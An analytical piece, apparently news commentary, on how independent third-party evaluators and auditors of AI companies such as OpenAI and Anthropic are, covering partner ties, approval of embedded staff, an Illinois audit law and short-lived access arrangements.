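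Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on one client, but an evaluator that also sells services with Anthropic still has a reason to avoid embarrassing its partner.

Goodfire's position raises similar doubts. The main readers of its work are OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, and help finding faults in models can be valuable, but the public shouldn't count this work as an audit.

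Under the Illinois law, the company still hires its auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other. The rule presumably allows an ordinary fee, because otherwise nobody could do the work. As in financial auditing, a company that hires its own auditor can look for a more agreeable one the next year. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on the industry. That would reduce the company's influence, but officials would need enough expertise to choose auditors well.

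In the voluntary programmes, the companies choose the evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. The terms Transluce published let OpenAI screen these staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. But a company could also use the approval power to exclude a known critic, and Transluce could reveal this only if its agreement allows it to discuss rejected staff.

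A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the measures under discussion included having the companies' employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Both measures would make leaks less likely. But staff might not speak freely with an observer present, and an evaluator that can work for only one laboratory at a time has more to lose if that laboratory stops working with it.

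Access can also end because nobody renews it. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. If OpenAI loosened one of ChatGPT's restrictions after the assessors left, they would find out the same way the public would. From 2028, a large developer covered by the Illinois law will be able to replace its auditor but will have to hire another.
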